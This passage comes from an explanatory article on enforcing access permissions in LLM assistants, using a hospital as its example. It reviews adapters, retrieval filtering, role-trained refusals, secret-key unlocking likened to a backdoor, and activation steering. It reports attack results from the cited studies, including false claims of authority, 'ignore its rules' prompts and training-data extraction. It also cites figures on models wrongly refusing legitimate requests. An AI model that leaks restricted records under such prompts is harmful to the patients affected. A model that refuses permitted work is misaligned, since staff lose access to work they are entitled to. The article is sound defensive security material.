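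European data-protection law also depends on how large the chance is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if, for every person in that data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including information that the operator or other party already holds. This counts against the hospital, because the insurer already holds parts of many patients' files.

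This test is more lenient than the combined label because it tolerates an insignificant chance of a leak. But a model with a low average risk could still fail if the risk to a single patient with a rare syndrome is too high. Who can query the model also matters, since regulators may accept different levels of testing for an internal model than for a public one. Output filters count only towards reducing the likelihood of leaks through queries. Passing a set of attack tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If the assistant is not anonymous, the hospital may still be able to run it, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the personal data in the model.

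### Least privilege for the model itself

The combined label and the legal test are both easier to manage if the hospital trains the model on less data. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. For a model, minimisation is a matter of access control as well as privacy compliance, because changing a user's role later will not remove a record from the weights. The NSA guidance lists both minimisation and access controls for the data collection and processing stage.

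Suppose the assistant drafts cardiology discharge letters. It needs earlier letters but no bills. It should also know which psychiatric drugs affect the heart, but a published drug reference can supply that without any patient's notes. With only cardiology records left in the training data, the combined label shrinks to {cardiology}, and cardiologists, psychiatrists and the university team may all use the assistant. However, it may write worse letters for patients who have both a heart condition and a psychiatric illness.

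Removing duplicates from the training data lowers the risk of memorisation but does not loosen the access label. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites a tenfold reduction in memorised output when exact and near duplicates are removed before training. The cleaning program has to look for copies across departments, and it needs a rule for labelling the copy it keeps. If it finds the same summary in a psychiatric note and a cardiology letter, and keeps only the letter under its old label, the psychiatric restriction is lost. The remaining copy should take the stricter label unless the psychiatry steward has agreed to share the text.

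Removing names, addresses and patient numbers takes out the details that most easily identify patients, but they may still be recognisable, as in the UK Biobank case, so the text keeps its label. Under the EDPB opinion, regulators should examine how a developer chose and filtered its sources and, if it decided against anonymous or pseudonymised data, why. The hospital should therefore record why it admits each source.

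### What training for one task cannot hide

Careful data selection does not ensure that a model learns only what its task requires. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych et al., 2024) proves that this is impossible under realistic conditions. In the paper's setting, a user converts a record X into a representation Z, a list of numbers much like an embedding, and sends only Z to a service that must predict a label Y, such as a diagnosis. Ideally, Z would help predict Y and reveal nothing else.

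Some leakage is unavoidable because Y itself can reveal other facts. In the researchers' collection of face photographs, for example, the label "attractive" gave away some information about gender. Their definition therefore counts only what an observer learns from Z beyond what Y already reveals. Z satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

Pr[correct guess of S from Z and Y] / Pr[correct guess of S from Y alone] ≤ 2^γ

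The researchers measure usefulness on the same scale, for instance as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which Z improves the best guess of Y, and prove that it cannot exceed γ. Suppose half of all patients have a certain diagnosis, and a service using Z guesses correctly whether a patient has it 90% of the time, instead of 50% without Z. Correct guesses are then 1.8 times as frequent, so there must be some attribute that an observer who already knows the diagnosis can guess correctly at least 1.8 times as often with Z as without it.

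The proof covers data with finitely many possible values and assumes that every record has a nonzero chance of having any of the labels. This fits many diagnoses, because doctors can disagree about the same record. Since the label depends on the record, Z cannot reveal more about the label than about the whole record. A useful Z must therefore help an observer tell records apart. Knowing the label would normally remove some of that advantage by ruling out certain records. Under the assumption, it rules out none, so Z can still expose something that the label does not. In the extreme case, the exposed attribute is roughly the record's identity.

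The assumption fails when the record fully determines the label, for example when the task is to check whether a bill exceeds a fixed sum. The user can then send only the answer, which reveals nothing else about the record.

In experiments with 12 attributes of the face photographs, each task had at least one attribute for which the observer's gain exceeded Z's usefulness for the task. When the researchers trained the model to hide the attribute that leaked most, another leaked instead, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They found the same trade-off in Texas hospital discharge records.

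The theorem does not identify the attribute that leaks, which may be a meaningless combination of details rather than a diagnosis. Stadler and colleagues acknowledge that protecting a narrower class of attributes might allow a better trade-off. Their result also does not directly cover memorised text, because Z represents the record that a user submits. Callers at the hospital's API normally see only answers, so the result matters more if the hospital sends embeddings of patient notes to the university for cardiology research. If the embeddings are useful for predicting an uncertain diagnosis, they will also reveal something beyond that diagnosis, whatever technique the hospital used to produce them.

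## Separate models, adapters and document stores for separate permissions

Only the patient-safety officer may read every record that went into the hospital's combined assistant, so only the officer may use it. The hospital can serve more people by building a separate component from each department's records and loading, for each query, only the components whose records the caller may read. A component can be a whole model, an adapter (a small set of extra, separately trained weights that can be attached to a base model or left off) or a store of documents. No prompt from a cardiologist can extract a note from the psychiatry component, because that component isn't loaded for the cardiologist's queries.

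Training one model to answer according to the user's role is a weaker protection, because the restricted knowledge stays in the model's weights and the model has to predict when to refuse. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) report that models trained this way wrongly granted 24% to 34% of unauthorised requests on one dataset.

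### One model for each set of permissions

In the simplest design, the hospital trains a separate model for each set of departments whose records a user may be allowed to read, using only the records in that set. When a user logs in, ordinary software looks up their access rights and sends all their queries to the matching model.

With n departments, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. Three departments give seven: each department alone, the three pairs, and all three together. The hospital's current callers need only four of these. The cardiologist and the university team need {cardiology}, the billing clerk and the insurer need {billing}, the psychiatrist needs {cardiology, psychiatry}, and the patient-safety officer needs all three departments.

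Separate models pass the non-interference test, because the cardiologist's model never trains on psychiatric notes. But each model learns from less data, which *DOMBA* (2024) found can substantially reduce its usefulness. *DOMBA* proposes combining models under a mathematical bound on how far restricted data may expose a secret. This gives restricted data a little influence in return for better answers. Jayaraman and colleagues reject such compromises, including differential privacy, arguing that an organisation either achieves access control or does not.

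### One adapter for each department

Adapters avoid storing a whole model for every set of permissions. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model's weights alone and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them:

W′ = W + BA

W is one of the base model's weight matrices and is d × d. B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is much smaller than d. If d is 4,096 and r is 64, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many. Without the adapter, the server computes with W as it was before training on hospital records.

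Training a separate adapter for each department partly answers the objection in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that nobody can cleanly separate restricted knowledge from general ability. Each department's records change only that department's adapter, so nobody has to separate that knowledge after a model has mixed it.

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on this principle. The system divides the data by access category, splits large categories into smaller parts, and trains one adapter on each part. It also uses a retriever, a small statistical model that estimates which adapters suit a question. For each query, the retriever ranks the adapters, and the system excludes any the user may not use and attaches the best remaining one, or an average of the best two or three, to the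 base model. In the paper's example, a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist gets an answer based on patients' payments, and the finance employee gets one based on payroll and supply costs.

To test the system, the researchers treated 21 websites as separate access categories. They gave the model the first half of a web page and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

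| Base model | Perplexity with the page's adapter allowed | With that adapter barred |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Blocking access to the adapter removes most of the model's ability to complete the pages, but it cannot remove what the base model already learned. If the base model was trained on public web text, its training data may include some of these pages. It should not include a hospital's private notes unless someone has already leaked them.

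The retriever ranked the right adapter first for 69% to 81% of the pages. Averaging several adapters worked badly. Averaging the best two raised Mistral's perplexity from 1.9 to 34.8 and Gemma's from 3.1 to 588. A psychiatrist whose question needs both cardiology and psychiatry therefore cannot expect a good answer from averaging the two adapters.

*AC-LoRA* (NeurIPS 2025) stores each adapter with embeddings of the documents it was trained on. For each query, it selects adapters that the user may use and whose embeddings are similar to the query, then weights their contributions by similarity. Combining them requires no additional training. *Secure LLM inference*, by Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues, describes an IBM framework that also combines adapters with role-aware authorisation.

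### Choosing the adapter without leaking

A router, the software that chooses an adapter for each query, can contain restricted information. For settings with strict security, *SEQR* (2025) rules out training a router on examples from several protected departments, because attackers may be able to recover information about those examples. Its method instead chooses the adapter that responds most strongly to the query, which requires no router training.

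The concern applies to AdapterSwap, whose retriever is fitted to samples from every category. If the hospital changed its psychiatric samples, the retriever might choose differently between two adapters that a cardiologist is allowed to use. This would reveal very little, but it means the system does not strictly satisfy non-interference. The hospital could avoid this by fitting a separate retriever for each set of permissions.

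Permission checks should also not depend on a learned prediction. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) gives each adapter a secret token derived from the organisation's key, and trains a small module to recognise the token and route the request. Knowledge stays in separate adapters, but a routing error could load the wrong one. An ordinary lookup of the user's rights avoids that risk, and a learned router can then choose among the permitted adapters.

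### What correct enforcement means

Jayaraman and colleagues give a formal definition of correct enforcement. They call a collection of records that require identical credentials a security domain. Let S_u be the domains that user u may access, and let W_s be the weights that training on domain s changes. The weights available for the user's answers are

W(S_u) = ⋃ W_s, for all s in S_u

Let S_u be the set of user u's domains. An answer is "relevant" to S_u if the model generates it using only the weights for those domains and weights that belong to no particular domain. Enforcement is correct if and only if every answer to every user is relevant to that user's domains.

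The researchers prove that three designs meet this definition. Activate trains one adapter per domain, then turns on every adapter the user may access and averages their effects inside the model. Merge also trains one adapter per domain, but combines their weights in advance for each set of permissions. Union trains a new adapter for each set of permissions, using the pooled records from the permitted domains. The proofs are short because each design gives users only adapters trained on domains they may access. The proofs assume that the surrounding system identifies the user's rights correctly and that nobody can tamper with those rights.

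Since software can fail to implement a correct design, the paper also defines an audit. An auditor logs in as a user with rights to S_u and asks a question drawn from that data. The auditor then asks the same question as a user whose domains, S_v, do not overlap with S_u. A score, relv, measures from 0 to 1 how strongly an answer reflects a set of domains. The system passes if the average difference, called the access advantage, reaches a chosen threshold α:

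E[relv(f(q), S_u) ⊖ relv(f(q), S_v)] ≥ α

The symbol ⊖ stands for whichever method of comparison the auditor uses, and the paper offers two. The Utility Gap Index (UGI) is the difference in answer quality between the right adapter and a wrong one. The Domain Distinguishability Index (DDI) uses membership inference to measure how reliably the auditor can tell the active domain's training records from another domain's. A DDI of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

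### Results of the audit

Jayaraman and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. GPQA has graduate-level science questions in three subjects, and WMDP covers three kinds of weapons knowledge. SimpleQA has short factual questions on ten topics, and RCV1 has Reuters news articles in four categories. PubMedQA contains 200,000 medical articles, which the researchers used software to sort into ten groups.

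For users with access to one domain, the average DDI on the first four datasets ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 across all membership tests and both models. On PubMedQA it ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, depending on the model and the test. The utility gap on PubMedQA was close to zero because the ten groups are so alike that the wrong adapter answers about as well as the right one. A hospital that split one department's notes between two wards would probably get similar results.

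The next table shows the utility gap for Llama when a user has two domains, measured by the share of answers that match the reference word for word. The paper treats a gap above 0.2 as enough to infer that access control is working.

| Dataset | Domains | Training examples | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3 | 2,936 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 3 | 360 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
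| SimpleQA | 10 | 4,089 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 4 | 45,622 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Activate and Merge score well below 0.2 on GPQA and RCV1 because their adapters interfered with each other. Even the right combination of adapters answered poorly, so it had little advantage over the wrong one. The low scores therefore don't show that either method leaked. For this reason, Jayaraman and colleagues prefer DDI as evidence of enforcement, though they note that it is only as good as the best available membership test.

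Both measures are averages, so an audit that relies on them can miss rare faults. A fault that sent one query in 10,000 to the wrong adapter would hardly change either score, but it could still expose a patient's data. The hospital should also log which adapter the server attached to each request and check it against the caller's permissions.

### The cost of more combinations

The table below counts what the hospital would have to build to cover every possible set of permissions, and what it would have to redo after deleting one cardiology record.

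| Design | Three departments | Ten departments | After deleting a cardiology record, with three departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per set | 7 models | 1,023 models | Retrain 4 models |
| One adapter per department | 3 adapters | 10 adapters | Retrain 1 adapter |
| Merge | 3 trained and 4 merged adapters | 10 trained and 1,013 merged | Retrain 1, merge 3 again |
| Union | 7 adapters | 1,023 adapters | Retrain 4 adapters |
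| Document store | No training | No training | Delete the document and its index entries |

Storage is manageable for three departments. If each adapter takes 3% of the base model's space, as in the matrix above, seven adapters take about a fifth of that space. Ten departments would need 1,023 adapters, which would take as much space as 32 base models. Union also requires more training. With three departments, each appears in four of the seven sets, so the hospital would train on every record four times. In Jayaraman and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the data took from a few minutes to a couple of hours on eight high-end processors.

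Real organisations need far fewer sets than the maximum; the hospital needs only four. But fine-grained rights can raise the number again. If each insurer may read only its own customers' bills, "billing" is no longer one security domain, and the hospital needs a separate billing adapter for every insurer. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps and scales poorly beyond a handful of domains. Sun and colleagues make the same criticism of fixed partitions in general.

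Merging keeps answers fast because the server attaches a single adapter, however many domains it represents. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared merging with averaging the scores of separate domain adapters, which gave more useful results but took time in proportion to the number of domains. It also tested whether a more sophisticated merging method would reduce interference, and found no consistent benefit. Llama's accuracy on merged SimpleQA topics was about 0.5% with either merging method, so low that the test could hardly have shown a difference.

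Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that merged adapters offer modular composition but not strict isolation. They measured a DDI of about 0.61 for merged adapters and treat it as a privacy weakness because it is above chance. Jayaraman and colleagues would call the same score weak enforcement because it is far below 1. Both readings have some merit, because a high score shows both that the right adapter is active and that its users can tell which records it was trained on. Neither paper's scores show that an unauthorised user obtained data.

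Merging adapters creates a risk even when the user is authorised to see all the data. A psychiatrist may be allowed to read both cardiology and psychiatry records, but a letter to the university's cardiology team should contain only cardiology information. With a merged adapter, the draft may include psychiatric details. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the psychiatrist activate only the cardiology role for that session, so that the server loads only the cardiology adapter.

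### Fetching documents under the user's permissions

The hospital can also keep patient records out of the weights and use retrieval-augmented generation. An indexing program splits each document into passages and stores each passage with an embedding and the document's permission label. For each question, the system looks up the caller's rights and adds to the prompt only the relevant passages those rights cover. Jayaraman and colleagues extend their definition to this design by requiring the search engine to take its context only from the user's domains, but they do not test it.

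Document stores suit fine-grained permissions better than adapters do. An insurer's search can cover exactly its own customers' bills, and a changed label takes effect without retraining. However, the separation is lost if the hospital also fine-tunes the shared model on restricted records. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues warn in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) that adding retrieval to such a model increases the risk of leaks.

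The system can apply permissions before or after the search. Suppose it puts ten passages in the prompt, and eight of the ten closest to a cardiologist's question are psychiatric passages that the cardiologist may not read. If it filters after the search, only two passages remain, even though the store may hold useful cardiology passages ranked lower. If it filters first, the search returns the ten closest passages that the cardiologist may read.

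Filtering search results after retrieval can also leak information without showing any forbidden text. A cardiologist who searches for a patient's name with the word "psychosis" and gets an unusually short list may guess that some passages were hidden. In keyword search, the ranking can leak too, because many systems give more weight to words that are rare across the whole collection, including documents the user cannot open.

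Fast search software avoids comparing the question with every passage, often by following links between similar ones. If filtering by permission first excludes most passages, the search may slow down or miss good matches. The hospital could build a separate index for each set of permissions, but the number of combinations would again multiply. It is still safer to filter first, then check permissions again for the selected passages before they enter the prompt.

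### Where the separation can break

**Stale permissions.** An index often holds a copy of each document's permissions. If the hospital updates that copy every night, a psychiatrist who changes jobs at nine in the morning can still search the old department's notes until midnight. The second check solves this if it looks up current rights in the records system. It covers only ten passages, so it need not take long. If the records system doesn't respond, the assistant should leave the passages out.

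**Shared caches.** An assistant may cache answers to common questions to save computing time. If it looks them up by the wording of the question alone, a cardiologist who asks what medication a patient takes could receive the answer it gave a psychiatrist. Each user, or at least each exact set of permissions, needs a separate cache, and cached answers must expire when permissions or documents change.

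Adapters have a similar problem in the server's cache. Servers often reuse intermediate calculations for text that many prompts share, and the results depend on which adapter was active. If the server reuses calculations made with the psychiatry adapter to answer a cardiologist, the psychiatric records influence the answer. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) leaves to future research how to isolate requests when adapters from several owners share one base model. It suggests checking which adapter is in memory, and which one produced each answer, while the server is reusing caches.

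Suppose a program writes a nightly summary of each patient's file, using records from all three departments. Under the label-combination rule, the summary needs all three labels, so only the patient-safety officer may read it. If the program saves it in the cardiology folder with only a cardiology label, every later permission check will work correctly and still release psychiatric information. The hospital can instead write one summary per department, or have the assistant summarize on request only the documents the reader may see.

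For convenience, developers may let the assistant search with a service account that can open every record, and instruct the model to withhold whatever the user should not see. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone with few rights can get it to use its greater rights on their behalf. The instruction is also a weak safeguard; Jayaraman and colleagues tested access control by prompt as a comparison and found it ineffective. The assistant should pass the user's verified identity to the document store, and the store should return only what both the user and the assistant may read.

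### What authorised callers can still extract

If the labels, the permission lookup and the shared components are all sound, a restricted record cannot affect an unauthorised user's answer. This guarantee covers the records in the restricted component, but not copies of them, or clues to their contents, in other departments' files.

Separation also does not limit what a caller can take from a component they are allowed to use. AdapterSwap's best result was a perplexity of 1.9, for Mistral completing its own training documents. This is equivalent to a choice between about two equally likely tokens at each step. Such good recall helps a legitimate user, but it also makes the adapter a promising target for training data extraction. The university team may be entitled to consult cardiology records for an approved study, but not to copy the whole collection. With a document store, the team could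 request one patient's record after another and receive accurate text each time, even if the model had memorised nothing.

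## Training one model to answer according to the user's role

Adapters and document stores work well when an organisation can sort its records by who may read them. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, argue that large organisations cannot do this thoroughly, because a single document often mixes open and restricted facts. A discharge letter may contain a date the billing clerk needs and a diagnosis the clerk should not see. The alternative is to give one model all the records and train it to withhold whatever the caller's role does not cover.

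Such a model can fail by giving callers information they are not authorized to see, or by withholding information they are. A model that refuses every request never discloses anything improperly, so a test has to report both kinds of error.

### Stating the policy in the prompt

In the simplest method, software looks up the caller's role and adds it to the system prompt along with the access rules. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, which the model processes before the user's question. This method requires no training, and rule changes take effect immediately. But the model may misapply the rules or follow a user's instruction to ignore them.

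*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) compared prompts that said nothing about disclosure with prompts that explicitly allowed it where relevant. On tasks that did not need the private details, models disclosed them 38% of the time without an instruction and 75% with permission. If the hospital tells its assistant that psychiatrists may see psychiatric details, the assistant may start putting those details into letters that don't need them.

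Models also have trouble refusing unauthorized requests while still answering authorized ones. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) put a secret and its password in the prompt, so the model had to compare passwords, which a line of ordinary code would do without error. GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused every direct request that lacked the right password, but they often handled fewer than 85% of valid requests correctly.

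*CredLeakBench* (2026), which tested whether AI agents give login details to phishing sites, found the same tension in a newer model, Opus 4.8. When explicitly instructed to log in, the model leaked the details in 31.2% of cases and wrongly refused 6.6% of legitimate tasks. When it acted on its own initiative, leaks fell to 1.8% but wrongful refusals rose to 88.3%.

### Adding a separate check

An operator can take the access decision away from the model that writes the answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that turn questions into database queries. The study used 233 databases from two public collections, Spider and BIRD, each with four roles, ranging from one with full access to one that could read only a few harmless tables. Ordinary software then worked out which questions could be answered from the tables and columns each role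 was allowed to read.

One design put the policy in the prompt of a single model, which decided whether to allow the question and wrote the query. In the two-step design, a model wrote the query without the policy in its prompt, and GPT-4o-mini checked the query before it ran. The researchers also fine-tuned models on Spider questions paired with the correct decisions. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for refusals.

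| Design | Spider: unauthorised requests allowed | Spider: refusals that were wrong | BIRD: unauthorised requests allowed | BIRD: refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, policy in prompt | 29% | 9% | 24% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with checker | 14% | 11% | 5% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B, policy in prompt | 44% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B, with checker | 16% | 9% | 13% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 7% | 6% | 19% | 44% |

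In one example, a user who could see names and departments but not salaries asked for the average salary. The single model wrote the forbidden query, and the checker caught it because the query named the salary column. But a checker has to be capable. When Mistral-7B checked GPT-4o-mini's Spider queries, about half of the refusals were wrong. Fine-tuning gave the best results on Spider but did much worse on BIRD, whose databases and policies are more complex.

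Longer policies made every design less reliable. The checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.90 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 with policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that wrongful permissions rose to 33% with the longest policies. That is hard to reconcile with the 97% recall they report for the same test, so their overall scores are safer to rely on than their breakdown by error type.

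Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found that newer checkers vary widely in accuracy. They tested them on 1,215 requests, 767 permitted and 448 forbidden, from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that evaluate access policies. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the forbidden requests, while GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model designed to apply policies, refused 174 of the permitted ones. Following Qwen3.5-27B with Safeguard as a second reviewer eliminated the one wrongful approval but blocked 171 more permitted requests.

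A broken checker can also look careful if it is judged by how many requests it blocks. In another of the paper's tests, Qwen3.5-9B had to explain its decision in a set format, but for 117 to 124 of the 160 inputs, its output contained no decision the software could read. The software blocked all of those requests, whether or not they were lawful.

OpenFGA and Cedar themselves made the correct decision every time. When a request names the data it needs, as a database query does, ordinary software can check permissions. A model is useful mainly for free text, where the system first has to work out what information an answer contains.

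### Fine-tuning on role-tagged examples

Fine-tuning can teach a model the policy through examples that pair a role and a question with either an answer or a refusal. Almheiri and colleagues invented two organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervised everyone directly, while the other had four departments with managers. They fine-tuned six open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples per dataset.

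On questions adapted from Dolly, a public collection of instructions, the models that wrongly granted 24% to 34% of unauthorised requests also wrongly refused 17% to 23% of authorised ones. On questions written for the invented organisations, they wrongly granted 30% to 50% and wrongly refused 5% to 15%. A small classifier that only decided whether to grant access did better on the Dolly questions, wrongly granting 19% and wrongly refusing 5%.

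The models rejected nearly all Dolly requests from roles that did not exist in the organisation, but only 66% to 76% of those from real roles without the necessary rights. A hospital would face the second case every day. However, the Dolly permissions came from automatically grouping similar questions, so a real policy with clearer boundaries may be easier to learn.

Almheiri and colleagues also tested prompts that falsely claimed authority, for example by saying the user was the chief executive. A classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after training on similar examples. The study did not cover adding or changing roles after training, which a hospital would need to do whenever it reorganised a department.

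*Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned models to write out a permission check before each answer. The model states which permission the question requires and which the user has, then decides whether they match. On the WMDP questions about weapons knowledge, users with the wrong permission got past this check at most 0.27% of the time, even with prompts designed to defeat it. Users with no permission got past the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, in 6.5% of ordinary attempts and up to 9% of attacks. On a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy for authorised users was 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with models fine-tuned without access rules.

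These attack success rates may be too low, because Li and colleagues counted every answer containing the word "Sorry" as a refusal, so an answer that apologised and then disclosed the information would have counted as one. Klisura and colleagues saw Mistral-7B do something similar, writing "Access Denied" and then continuing with all or part of the forbidden query.

A model can also learn to give a less detailed answer instead of refusing. Srivastav and colleagues rewarded models for giving the level of detail suited to each role and penalized them for revealing restricted facts, including in paraphrase. On business and clinical records, their models gave an appropriate level of detail in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods. For the discharge letter, such a model could give the clerk the date without the diagnosis. The method relies on another system to verify the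 user's role.

### A secret key that unlocks knowledge

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to release restricted knowledge only when the system prompt contains a secret key of ten random tokens. For each restricted question, the preferred response in the training data is a full answer if the key is present and a refusal if it is absent. The technique resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model to change its behaviour.

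Researchers tested three Llama models on questions that patients had sent to doctors. The published precision and recall imply that, without the key, the models answered less than 1% of the restricted questions. Another test used invented biographies of 200 authors, a tenth of whom were restricted. All three models had F1 scores above 97%, but only one test question in 11 was a restricted question asked without the key, so answering those questions hardly lowered the score. Precision and recall imply that Llama 2 13B answered about 1% of them, Llama 3 8B about 11% and Llama 2 7B about 17%. The models also refused 2% to 5% of the questions they should have answered.

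Guessing the key is a much smaller risk. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token keys. The researchers tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and none worked, though so few trials provide little evidence about keys that are almost right.

A key is also hard to manage. SudoLM has one fixed key and two levels of access, so it cannot give cardiology, psychiatry and billing different access. If someone leaks the key, the hospital has to retrain the model, whereas an administrator can replace an ordinary password in seconds. *Locket* (2025) warns that people can also extract such passwords from a model's weights and share them, although this requires access to the weights. The hospital could keep the key on its server and add it after an ordinary login, but then the login would decide who gets access. A key is more useful for choosing between separate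 adapters. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, all 3,922 test prompts reached the correct adapter, including prompts with nearly correct keys.

### Steering the model's activations

As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. Steering changes these numbers without changing the model's weights. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (AAAC) first runs sample questions under each permission and averages the activations at a few middle layers. The average for each permission p, written c_p, is called its anchor.

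When a caller asks a question, the system measures how far the activation h lies from the caller's anchor. It answers normally if the distance is small and refuses if it is large. In between, it adds a correction to the activation:

v = α(c_p − h) − β Σ (c_j − h), summed over every permission j that the caller lacks

The first part moves the activation towards what the caller may see, and the second moves it away from what the caller may not see. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02, because stronger steering made the answers worse.

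AAAC was tested on 11,000 questions covering five company departments. The table shows how often users who pretended to have another role got past the controls.

| Model | No permission rules | Rules in the prompt | AAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

In the paper, AAAC reduced permission violations by up to 86.5% and successful prompt attacks by up to 90.7%, compared with a prompt that contains no permission rules. Compared with a prompt that states the rules, which is what an operator would otherwise use, it reduced successful attacks by 64% to 73%. The violation score counts restricted terms in the output, so it can miss paraphrases. The paper gives no separate rate of wrongful refusals, but on Gemma, the score for satisfying authorised requests fell from 0.81 with rules in the prompt to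 0.75 with AAAC.

PERMIT, the method of Sun and colleagues, learns which parts of the activation to change. Comparing activations with and without permission instructions showed that a few directions account for most of the difference. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions captured 80% of the variation. PERMIT adjusts the activation only within a small set of such directions:

h′ = h + αRᵀ(ψ_k(Rh) − Rh)

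Here R extracts the permission-related part of the activation, ψ_k is the adjustment learned for permission k, and α sets its strength.

The tests of PERMIT used about 16,000 healthcare documents, with four staff roles and four permission levels for each role. With no rules, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each leaked restricted information in about 97% of answers. Rules in the prompt reduced this to 9.0% for Llama and 42.2% for Qwen, while PERMIT reduced it to 0.0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen. Llama gave permitted information about as accurately with PERMIT as with rules in the prompt, and Qwen was much more accurate with PERMIT. When users falsely claimed higher privileges or told the model to ignore its rules, Llama leaked restricted information in 14.0% of cases with rules in the prompt and 1.0% with PERMIT.

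### How a small failure rate adds up

With every method that relies on refusal, the psychiatric note remains in the model's weights or its prompt. A refusal is only the model's behaviour on one occasion, and the caller can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, a caller who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

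| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always refuses one question and always answers another, repeating the first gains nothing. A caller who learns from each refusal and rewords the question may do better than the formula predicts. A successful attempt may also reveal only a minor detail, not the diagnosis the caller wanted.

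The expected number of leaks is the same whether or not the model's errors are independent. If 500 employees each ask 20 questions a year that go beyond their access rights, and the model wrongly answers 1% of them, the hospital should expect about 100 disclosures a year, even if nobody is trying to defeat the system. A cap on attempts reduces the opportunities for a leak but doesn't make any single refusal more reliable.

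Ruling out a failure rate this low takes many trials. If 300 independent trials produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a leak, and the result would hold only for the kinds of questions tested.

### Where refusals are good enough

Role-conditioned answers can still be a reasonable choice when the users are known staff and a leak would do little harm. Employees log in under their own names and could lose their jobs for misusing the system, and 100 attempts to get the same forbidden fact would stand out in a log. The hospital might use this method to keep draft rotas or unfinished budgets out of answers to most staff. It may accept that a nurse occasionally sees next month's rota early in return for having one assistant that everyone can use. Sun and colleagues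 offer no formal security guarantee for PERMIT, and recommend using it alongside existing access control, not as a replacement.

Wrongful refusals matter even in low-stakes uses. Jing and colleagues warn that users who are repeatedly refused in error may turn the control off or grant broader permissions. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate questions, a cardiologist who asks 40 of them a day would get about two refusals, and might well ask for a role with wider access.

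Psychiatric notes need stronger protection, even from known staff. An employee curious about a neighbour needs only one successful answer, and a single plausible question may not look suspicious in the log. The insurer has a financial reason to keep asking. To guard against both, the hospital should keep the notes in a separate component and rely on refusals only to enforce less sensitive distinctions among people allowed to use the same component.

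## What each API caller may see and set

The university team needs answers about cardiology records for an approved study. It does not need book-length answers or the probability the model assigned to each word. Separate components determine which records can affect an answer, but the hospital still has to apply least privilege when deciding how to identify each caller, what the caller may ask the API to do, and how much detail each answer includes.

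### Keys, scopes and revocation

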